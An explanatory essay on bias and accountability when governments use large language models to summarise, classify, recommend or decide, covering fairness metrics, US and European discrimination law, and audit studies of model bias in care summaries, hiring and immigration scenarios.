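# Bias and Accountability When Governments Use Large Language Models to Make Decisions

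## The argument against language models in public decisions

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Over the past few years, governments have started using these programs in public decisions, meaning decisions by a public body that grant, refuse, regulate or penalise. Officials use them to summarise case files, sort letters from the public, draft regulations and suggest outcomes. Governments buy most of them from private companies. Critics argue that the models are biased, that a single model repeats its bias in every case, and that nobody can be held accountable for a decision based on a program whose workings nobody can understand. Defenders reply that officials are biased too, and that the public seldom learns how an official reached a decision either.

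### What a language model is

A language model generates text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes the steps. The model splits the input into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts each token into a list of numbers. It uses all of these lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

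Suppose an official asks a language model to summarize an interview, and the summary so far reads "The applicant left Kabul in". The model now assigns high probabilities to tokens for years and months. The right year will probably have the highest probability because it is in the transcript, but no separate step checks it. The model also picks tokens partly by chance, so the same transcript can produce two different summaries.

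The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training. First they have the program predict next or missing words in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. After each guess, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After billions or trillions of guesses, the program can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions. The developers then train it on much smaller sets of sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies until it follows instructions. Fourie and colleagues count this second round as two stages, fine-tuning and alignment. The finished program's replies largely omit what the training text omits, and they reflect the preferences of the people who gave the ratings.

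A prompt is the written request given to a model, and it can include whole documents. An agency or its supplier can add a system prompt, which consists of standing instructions that come before the official's request and that the official may never see. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, warns that replies tend to lean towards whatever view the prompt implies. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) therefore wants anyone who reviews an output to see the prompt as well.

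Models also differ in who holds the weights. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the weights and training data secret, and an agency uses the model by sending text to the company's or a partner's servers and receiving text back. The main models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are proprietary. Anyone may download, run and test an open-weight model, although its training data may still be secret. An agency can run such a model on its own machines. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that this can let the agency use the model on sensitive files that a proprietary service could not take.

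Governments use both open-weight and closed models. The campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch surveyed the British, German and Swiss governments. Its *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes Switzerland's GovGPT, which runs on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Britain's Redbox, which passed requests to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Redbox had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now get Microsoft's Copilot free. The Cabinet Office is moving to Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT.

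### Four roles in a decision

A model can summarise the file, classify it, recommend an outcome or decide.

Summarising is probably the most common role for language models in public decisions, and the hardest for outsiders to see. The UK Home Office has tested it on asylum interviews. Officials also used Redbox for research and to condense documents, and it was handling 30,000 messages a week in 2025. The official still makes the decision, but an official who reads only the summary cannot weigh what it leaves out.

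A model classifies when it sorts cases or documents into categories. In August 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a generative AI tool to analyse public comments on its proposed rules, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Classification can come very close to the decision itself. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to label humanities grants that the government then cancelled.

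A model recommends when it proposes an outcome that an official can accept or change. In May 2026, FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported on documents about SweetREX, a tool that DOGE introduced at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in summer 2025. The tool reviewed housing regulations section by section and proposed deletions. A slide presentation for the department's lawyers and policy staff described deletion as "the default case". The reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told staff to work only in the yellow cells of a spreadsheet. To request an unusual change, they had to explain it there as if to a co-worker, and the model would then make the change in the draft.

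A model makes a decision if its output takes effect without an official first choosing whether to act on it. Good examples are scarce. In September 2025, Albania named a virtual "AI minister", Diella, whose job, according to AlgorithmWatch, is to handle public procurement. That description of its purpose doesn't show whether any company has won or lost a contract on Diella's output alone.

These boundaries are less clear in practice. An official with ten minutes for each file may adopt whatever the model recommends, and a summary that omits an awkward fact can determine the outcome of a case before anyone makes a recommendation. Chatbots that answer questions from the public fall outside all four roles because they don't grant or refuse anything, but they can still mislead people. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly suggested that employers could take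 a cut of their workers' tips.

Official registers also miss much informal use. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

### Drafting and repealing rules

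Regulators also make public decisions, and one decision can bind a whole industry. In the United States, an agency that wants a new rule publishes a proposal with a long explanatory preamble, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final text. A court can strike down the rule if the agency adopted it without adequate reasoning or ignored important comments. The process takes months and sometimes years, which explains the appeal of giving part of the work to a model.

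In January 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft its rules with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, one attendee recalled. He entered a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, though by another account it lacked the text of the regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer of the department, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 attorneys,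 so it had fewer people to check Gemini's drafts.

A DOGE plan leaked in July 2025 called for running about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and marking some 100,000 for repeal before the first anniversary of Donald Trump's return to office. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* relayed those figures from *The Washington Post*, along with the claim that the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. It is uncertain how much came of the plan. The advocacy group Public Citizen notes that the department has never commented on whether it deployed SweetREX. Early in 2026, a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the wave of repeals had not reached White House reviewers. Aida's *Ticking the Boxes* records that DOGE had disbanded by then. According to Ascher, the Treasury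 has since reported a tool of its own that can identify regulations for repeal and draft the paperwork.

Transportation Department staff told ProPublica in January that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether more have followed. Federal law requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but an inventory need not link a tool to a particular rule. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, treats AI-written regulation as an established fact in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She adds that agencies do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings and that the text itself may not reveal it. Anyone who wanted to challenge a rule on this ground would first have to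 find out which rules AI helped write. The National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to make it disclose its use of AI in rulemaking.

### The argument, step by step

Critics rarely lay their case out as a chain of premises. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models are biased: they treat cases differently because of features that should not matter to the decision.
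2. A government that uses one model for all decisions of a kind repeats that model's bias in every case.
3. Nobody, the maker included, can read off from a model why it gave a particular output.
4. The owner of a proprietary model keeps its weights and training data secret, so outsiders cannot examine even what is there to examine.
5. So nobody can properly answer for a decision that a model makes or shapes.
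6. Human officials do better on these counts. Their biases differ from person to person, they can give their reasons, and someone can call them to account.
7. So governments should keep models out of public decisions.

These objections fall into two groups. Those about bias and its repetition concern injustice, and they would hold even if every model's workings could be perfectly explained. Those about unreadable and secret models concern accountability, which requires someone to explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A model whose decisions were all fair would still face this second kind of objection. Neither kind is a reason to reject models unless the officials they would replace do better. If a model is biased, but less so than the caseworker whose judgment it replaces, its bias is no reason to prefer the caseworker.

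Critics emphasize different steps of the argument. On bias, Fourie and colleagues note that training text comes mostly from a few languages and countries, so models can serve the people it leaves out less well. Public Citizen wants to keep AI out of rulemaking altogether. Writing for the group in *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) argues that models bring error, bias and arbitrariness into rules and cannot make the value judgments that rules require, such as what clean air is worth. She also expects that checking a model's evidence properly would take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. On repetition, AlgorithmWatch warns that when many officials put similar questions to chatbots, they may seem to have reached a consensus only because the chatbots gave them similar answers.

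Complaints about secrecy are loudest in Britain, where critics also worry about dependence on American suppliers. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the digital-rights campaigners Open Rights Group, counts more than 1,500 public contracts for AI of all kinds, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and finds no meaningful scrutiny of the systems. Its proposed remedies include open-source alternatives and an independent regulator. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how buying in a model divides responsibility among the developer, platform and agency, each with partial control. If the output discriminates, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is the training data, the model's design or the agency's own prompts. *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (Brown, 2026), written for the watchdog Revolving Door Project, argues that AI is already making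 the US government less transparent and less accountable.

Much of this criticism is older than language models. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, lists its standard examples: the Michigan system that wrongly flagged thousands of unemployment claimants for fraud, and the Dutch one that wrongly accused 20,000 families over child benefits. Neither system was a language model. Rystrøm and colleagues found that papers on AI in government often blur the differences between systems in this way. Of the 91 prominent papers they reviewed, 31 per cent opened with one type of system and then studied another, and 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support.

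Engstrom is also the argument's most thorough opponent. In *The Automated State* (2024), he contends that automation can cure bias and error as well as cause them, and that every failure can be matched with a success. He adds that the law has never demanded anything close to full transparency from government, and that much of the opacity critics blame on technology is legal and deliberate. American courts, for instance, rarely review an agency's choice of whom to investigate. Ascher takes a middle position. He regards the risks as familiar, because senior officials have always delegated to fallible subordinates and had to check their work, and he would let agencies use models much as they use junior staff. But he thinks plans to automate most of a rulemaking task, like those of DOGE and the Transportation Department, deserve extreme scepticism. Fourie and colleagues accept that models are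 biased but deny that decisions made with them must be unaccountable, since an agency can name a person to answer for each one.

Dooling, who is alarmed by AI-written rules, grants that the public has never known which employee or outside interest supplied the words of a regulation. She thinks this was tolerable only while people could assume that agencies controlled their own drafting. AlgorithmWatch also grants that bias and hidden influence have always been risks in government, but it wants new technology to reduce them. A model as prone to these faults as officials are would not meet that standard.

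## What makes a difference in treatment biased or unjust

An auditor can measure whether a model's results vary with a feature such as an applicant's name. There are several ways to do this, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. Measurement cannot establish whether the name should matter, or whether the people it disadvantages suffer an injustice.

### Three measures

In a swap test, an auditor takes a set of files, changes only the name (or the sex, age or similar detail) in each, and runs both versions through the model. The result is a swap gap:

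swap gap = share of files approved under name A − share of the same files approved under name B

The two versions differ only in the name, so the gap must come from the name or from chance. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, used a variant that made models choose between two candidates. He ran every choice twice, swapping the candidates' sexes or ethnicities the second time, so an unbiased model would pick men and women equally often.

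A swap gap is a net figure, so it can understate how often changing the name changes the result. If a model approves 9 per cent of files only under name A and 5 per cent only under name B, the gap is four percentage points, but the result changed in 14 per cent of files. Some of those changes may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a careful auditor also reruns files without changing anything.

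The second measure uses real applicants. P(approved | group A) stands for the share of group A's applicants whom the agency approves.

approval gap = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

Statistical parity means that groups are approved at the same rate. An agency can calculate the gap in approval rates from its records alone, but the gap is hard to interpret because the groups may differ in ways that properly affect the decision.

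The error gap avoids that problem by comparing only people who should have received the same answer. It has two forms because an agency can refuse someone eligible or approve someone ineligible.

wrongful-refusal gap = P(refused | eligible, group A) − P(refused | eligible, group B)

wrongful-approval gap = P(approved | ineligible, group A) − P(approved | ineligible, group B)

To calculate either, the auditor has to know the right answer in each case. A benefits agency can sometimes find it by investigating a sample of claims. An asylum authority seldom learns what happened to the people it sent home. If it treated its officials' past decisions as correct, a model that copied the officials' biases would appear to make no errors. When a regulator chooses between two drafts of a rule, there may be no right answer to compare them with.

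### What a gap of four points amounts to

Suppose a swap test finds that a model approves 62 per cent of files under one name and 58 per cent under another. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a rule of thumb for hiring, American regulators generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 58/62, or 0.94, so the model passes easily. But if 100,000 people with the second kind of name apply, the agency approves 58,000 of them, 4,000 fewer than if they had the first kind of name.

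The ratio also depends on the programme's overall approval rate. If the model approved only 8 per cent under one name and 4 per cent under the other, the gap would still be four points and 4,000 people would still lose an approval, but the ratio would be 0.5 and the model would fail the test.

The same regulation adds that differences too small to break the rule can still count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A four-point gap could easily be due to chance in a test of 100 files, but not in one of 100,000. There is also reason to be stricter with swap tests than with hiring figures. Two groups of real job applicants may differ in their qualifications, so some allowance makes sense, but the two sets of files in a swap test have the same qualifications.

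### Why the measures conflict

The measures can give very different results, even in a simple example. A model reads applications and gives each applicant either a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of being eligible. An official approves everyone who scores 90 per cent. The scores are calibrated, which means that within each group, 90 per cent of the people who score 90 per cent are eligible, as are 10 per cent of those who score 10 per cent. Half of group A is eligible, but only 30 per cent of group B is.

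| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score of 90%: approved | 500 (450 eligible) | 250 (225 eligible) |
| Score of 10%: refused | 500 (50 eligible) | 750 (75 eligible) |
| Wrongful refusals among the eligible | 50 of 500 (10%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| Wrongful approvals among the ineligible | 50 of 500 (10%) | 25 of 700 (3.6%) |

The approval gap is 25 points, and an eligible member of group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as an eligible member of group A. The swap gap can still be zero, because the model can produce these results without information about who belongs to which group.

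To bring wrongful refusals in group B down to 10 per cent, the official would have to approve 45 more of its eligible members. She cannot tell them apart from the other applicants with a score of 10 per cent, so she would have to approve about 450 of those 750 applicants, of whom about 405 would be ineligible. Many applicants with this score would then be approved in group B but none in group A, so changing the group on a file could change the result.

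Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of eligible people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of ineligible people. The last two conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores.

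The proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that is eligible, x the average score of its ineligible members and y the average score of its eligible members. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of eligible people, so the group's average score is p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, so that every ineligible person scores zero and every eligible person scores 100 per cent. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same share of eligible people. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only when the model predicts almost perfectly or the two groups have almost the same share of eligible people.

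Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let q be the share of approved people who are eligible, and m the wrongful-refusal rate. Then:

wrongful-approval rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × (1 − m)

If q is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both the same wrongful-approval rate and the same wrongful-refusal rate. For group B in the table, the formula gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75, or 3.6 per cent.

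Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, an older kind of algorithm that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both races, and both were right. Among the 6,150 Broward County defendants in the data, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones reoffended. With rates that far apart, an imperfect score that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

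None of this favours officials over models. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that it covers human decision-makers. It also doesn't justify every gap, because the share of people counted as "eligible" or "reoffending" may itself result from unequal treatment. Reoffending is usually measured by new arrests, and police don't watch every neighbourhood equally closely. The theorem doesn't justify a swap gap either, because a model can reach a swap gap of zero by ignoring the name, however much the groups differ.

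### Bias, error and political slant

A model that misreads one interview in five, whoever the applicant is, is inaccurate but not biased, while a fairly accurate model is still biased if nearly all of its few errors go against Somali applicants. Inaccuracy can be the bigger problem. If each misread interview led to a wrong decision, the inaccurate model would decide 20,000 of 100,000 cases wrongly, five times the number of approvals lost to the four-point gap. A third fault is noise, or random variation in how similar cases are decided, and human officials are well known for it.

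A model can also have a political slant, meaning that its outputs favour some values over others, such as economic growth over conservation. Rozado suggests that one source could be the training text, much of which comes from elite media and universities, but his experiments did not test this.

A politically slanted model can pass every test that swaps names, but it might still give one side's arguments more room when summarising public comments on a proposed rule. This is bias if the decision should ignore political views, as a decision on housing benefit should. It is harder to classify when the task is to write the rule, because that involves weighing aims such as growth and conservation. The objection then is that officials who answer to elected politicians should do the weighing, and a slant from training may affect the balance without their noticing.

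### When bias is an injustice

The simplest view is that bias is unjust because it treats like cases differently. On this view, the gap between 62 and 58 per cent is unjust whichever group gets the higher figure. In Rozado's tests, for example, when selection was a benefit such as a promotion or a loan, the models chose the woman in 56.4 per cent of pairs. A man who loses to a woman with an equally good file has the same complaint she would have had if he had been chosen. This view suits governments well because a public body is supposed to apply the same law to everyone.

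It is hard to decide which cases are alike. Computer scientists have proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment, but as Kleinberg and colleagues describe this rule, the measure of similarity has to come from outside the system, and most of the disagreement will be about that measure. Suppose a model marks down every applicant who has no birth certificate. It treats all such applicants alike. But in some countries many births go unregistered, and people from those countries will fail far more often for a reason that may have little to do with their claims. If that is unjust, the reason can't be that the model treats people with the same papers differently.

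Another answer is that bias is unjust when it makes already disadvantaged people worse off. This explains what is wrong with the birth-certificate rule, and why a gap against a group that employers and landlords have long turned away seems worse than an equal gap against a prosperous one. It also implies that there may be nothing wrong with a model that approves 62 per cent of a disadvantaged group and 58 per cent of everyone else on identical files, and that such a model may even be an improvement. That conclusion seems too quick, because some of the people outside the group will be poor or ill themselves, and the members of the disadvantaged group who gain may be its best-off. The advantage is also an accident of training that no official decided on, and the next version of the model might remove it.

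A third answer is that a decision is unjust if it depends on something that gives no reason for or against the applicant. This includes cases in which no group loses. In Rozado's tests, for instance, models given a benefit to award chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 57.2 per cent of the time. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that this kind of arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances, above all when the same algorithm shuts a person out of many opportunities at once. Their view has some support, up to a point, in the fact that many people accept a lottery for school places. But people in a lottery know that it is one, whereas a candidate who lost because of her place in the prompt would probably believe that someone had compared the two files on their merits.

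If a difference in treatment is judged by the reasons for it, whether a model may favour a disadvantaged group depends on the purpose of the decision. In a scholarship scheme meant to widen access, disadvantage is a reason to favour an applicant. An asylum authority has to decide whether someone faces persecution, so the applicant's sex or ethnicity is relevant only where it affects that risk.

This last account seems to fit public decisions best, because a statute usually specifies which features count. A legislature can pass a law to favour a group, and voters can object. A model's unplanned preference lacks that authority, whoever benefits from it. Disadvantage still matters, but mainly to how serious the wrong is, since a refusal does more harm to someone with few alternatives.

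### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado presents fairness as a choice between two ideals. Individual fairness means treating everyone the same regardless of group. Group fairness, as he describes it, sometimes means treating people differently because of their group to make outcomes more equal. He thinks AI systems will in practice prioritize one or the other. His own recommendations draw on both, since he would remove names and other clues to a person's group from the files and then monitor results by group in case disparities remain.

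In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces discrimination law at work. She worries that automated tools learn from data that don't sufficiently reflect all workers, and so turn away qualified people.

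Someone who objects to the birth-certificate rule doesn't fit neatly into either of Rozado's categories. She may only want a better way of checking identity, applied to everyone. Unequal results lead her to examine the rule, but she can accept them if the rule is sound. Equal error rates don't require equal outcomes either, since approval rates can still differ when a larger share of one group is eligible.

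Still, Rozado is right that officials must sometimes choose between unequal error rates and unequal treatment. In the numerical example, the official could equalise the rates of wrongful refusal only by treating people with the same score differently according to their group. Better information about the applicants might reduce the problem.

### Intended and unintended discrimination in law

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, without a good enough justification. European lawyers make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

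The American doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, forbade the requirements even if the company did not intend to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A worker must now first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

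Protection is weaker outside employment, where most public decisions fall. Since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, claimants relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection have had to show a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal effects. This makes it hard to classify a difference in results that appears when only the name in a case is swapped. The name changes the result, which looks like disparate treatment, but perhaps nobody at the agency or the model's maker intended it to.

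The federal government is retreating from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department, which planned to draft its rules with Gemini, rescinded its disparate-impact regulation in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, according to Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*.

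*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) makes the fullest case against the doctrine. It was issued on 9 June by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the government on the law. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. Its example is New Haven, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. The official who approves low-scoring applicants only in group B would be doing much the same thing.

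The office would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intent. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and tests would count as job-related unless shown to be arbitrary. Few screening models would fail that standard. Burrows asks whether the tool measures what the job requires, which is a much more demanding standard.

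The opinion has not changed the statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. But the four-fifths rule may not last much longer, because the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

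European law does not require proof of intent to establish discrimination. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive covers social security, education and housing as well as work. It does not apply to the conditions on which foreigners from outside the Union may enter and stay, so it leaves out much of asylum law. The European Convention on Human Rights can fill part of that gap. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on statistics to find that the Czech system of sending Roma children to special schools was discriminatory, without requiring proof of intent. A European benefits agency whose model refused far more applicants from one ethnic group could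 therefore have to justify the model even if nobody meant to discriminate. An American agency facing a constitutional claim on the same figures would have to do so only if the claimant could show a discriminatory purpose.

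## What tests of language models have found

Researchers have run swap tests on several kinds of public decision, or on close imitations of them. Most found some difference in how models treat people. The differences are usually small and often favour women and ethnic minorities, the opposite of what critics expect. None of the researchers tested a system that an agency was using on live cases.

### Summaries of care records

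The test closest to real casework is in Rickman's (2025) *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*. He used social workers' notes on the needs of 617 older people in one London authority. He had a model rewrite each note with the person's sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and discarded pairs that no longer matched sentence by sentence. He also left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, where a different summary might be justified. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were small open-weight models from 2024. The other two dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks.

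Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health than about women's, and described men's needs more bluntly.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for men | Uses for women |
|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| disabled | 18 | 1 |
| despite | 478 | 753 |

One pair of summaries concerned an 84-year-old living alone. Gemma wrote that Mr Smith "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the same notes about Mrs Smith, it wrote: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of an invented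 diagnosis. Gemma was therefore mostly omitting details from the women's summaries rather than inventing them in the men's.

Wording like this could change the care someone gets. A manager with many new cases might read only the summaries and send a social worker to Mr Smith first. A worker reviewing the case later might offer him more hours of care. Rickman expects that meeting the person would correct some of these impressions but not all. He did not measure any of these effects, and no official used the summaries to make decisions.

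Rickman's results also show that an auditor could easily misread such a gap. Software that scores the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men. A positive tone would help in a job reference, but an applicant for care needs the summary to describe how serious their problems are. Rickman had to discard one of his scoring programs because it gave different scores to versions of the original notes that differed only in the person's sex.

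Some differences within single pairs must be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The pattern appeared on several measures and again in about 400 artificial case notes, and Llama 3 did not show it in the same procedure. However, the result is for one small model that is now more than two years old. An authority choosing between two free models in 2024 could have picked one with this bias, and probably would not have known.

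### Applicants for jobs, visas and asylum

Several tests of models that judge applicants have found a modest preference for women. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching posts in a large public school district in Texas, each with a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, by changing the name, the pronouns and a few other clues. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier, then rated the files from 1 to 5 on whether the district should hire the applicant.

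On average, the models rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above white ones. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that if the district had hired everyone rated at or above a cutoff, hiring rates would have differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest differences when the cutoff was the highest rating. In further tests on GPT-3.5, one of the older models, the gaps remained when they told it to follow federal guidance on discrimination and when they changed the employer to a mostly white district in West Virginia. As far as the researchers know, the Texas district does not use algorithms to assess applicants.

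Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, found a larger preference for women in immigration decisions. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a US immigration officer and choose between two invented applicants, and repeated this with 10,000 pairs. Each profile combined nine features at random, including sex, country, job and reason for applying, which allowed Mao and Zhao to estimate the weight of each. In their statistical model, if a man and a woman are otherwise identical, then

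P(woman chosen) = 1/(1 + e^(−b))

where b is the weight that the language model gives to being a woman. It was 0.34 for GPT-3.5 and 0.52 for GPT-4, so the woman would win 58 per cent of such pairs with GPT-3.5 and 63 per cent with GPT-4.

Nationality had a less predictable effect. GPT-4 somewhat preferred applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Poland to otherwise identical applicants from India, and applicants from India to those from Mexico. Yet when Mao and Zhao interviewed GPT-4, it replied that people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny".

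Occupation mattered much more than sex. By the same formula, GPT-4 would choose a doctor over an otherwise identical janitor about 94 times in 100. Preferring doctors is proper in a visa scheme for skilled workers but not in asylum decisions. Mao and Zhao estimated only the average weight of each feature across people seeking work, joining relatives and fleeing persecution, so their figures cannot show whether GPT-4 gave occupation less weight for refugees. Both models are now old, and they received only a short list of facts, whereas an official would have a file and an interview.

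Rozado's experiments covered more kinds of decision and used 20 somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to choose which of two people should receive asylum, urgent treatment or custody of a child, and in other scenarios which should face arrest, eviction or deportation. The preference for women described earlier appeared only when selection was a benefit, and it was not significant in the two medical scenarios. When selection was a harm, the models chose the man in 51.3 per cent of pairs, close to even. The preference seems to be tied to granting benefits, because a model that valued women more highly should have protected them from deportation too.

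Ethnicity made even less difference. Across all the models combined, Rozado found that white candidates won benefits slightly less often, but the gap disappeared when he removed the line stating each person's ethnicity and kept the names. Removing the line stating each person's sex reduced the women's share only from 56.4 to 54.1 per cent.

Models wrote all the files for these experiments, so they may lack the awkward details of real ones. The task was also artificial, because an asylum authority decides whether each person needs protection rather than picking the better of two claimants. Rozado mentions an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but treated men and women more equally when assessing each résumé alone.

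### Dialect and unclear cases

Names are easy for researchers to change, but a file can also reveal someone's background in other ways, such as dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) compared the effects of names and dialect in 19 models, including GPT-5. Törnberg first put different names into short biographies and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 called people with Arab and Black names employable more often than people with white names, by an average of 7.6 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. He then gave the models short texts in two versions, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 called the speaker of the dialect less employable, by an average of 30.5 points.

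That last figure comes from only 15 pairs of texts. An employer might also argue that formal English matters for some jobs, but a benefits agency could hardly argue that it matters in a claimant's letter. People who deal with governments write letters and answer interview questions in their own words, so the dialect result may be more relevant to public decisions than the result about names. An auditor who changed only names would have concluded that these models favour Black applicants.

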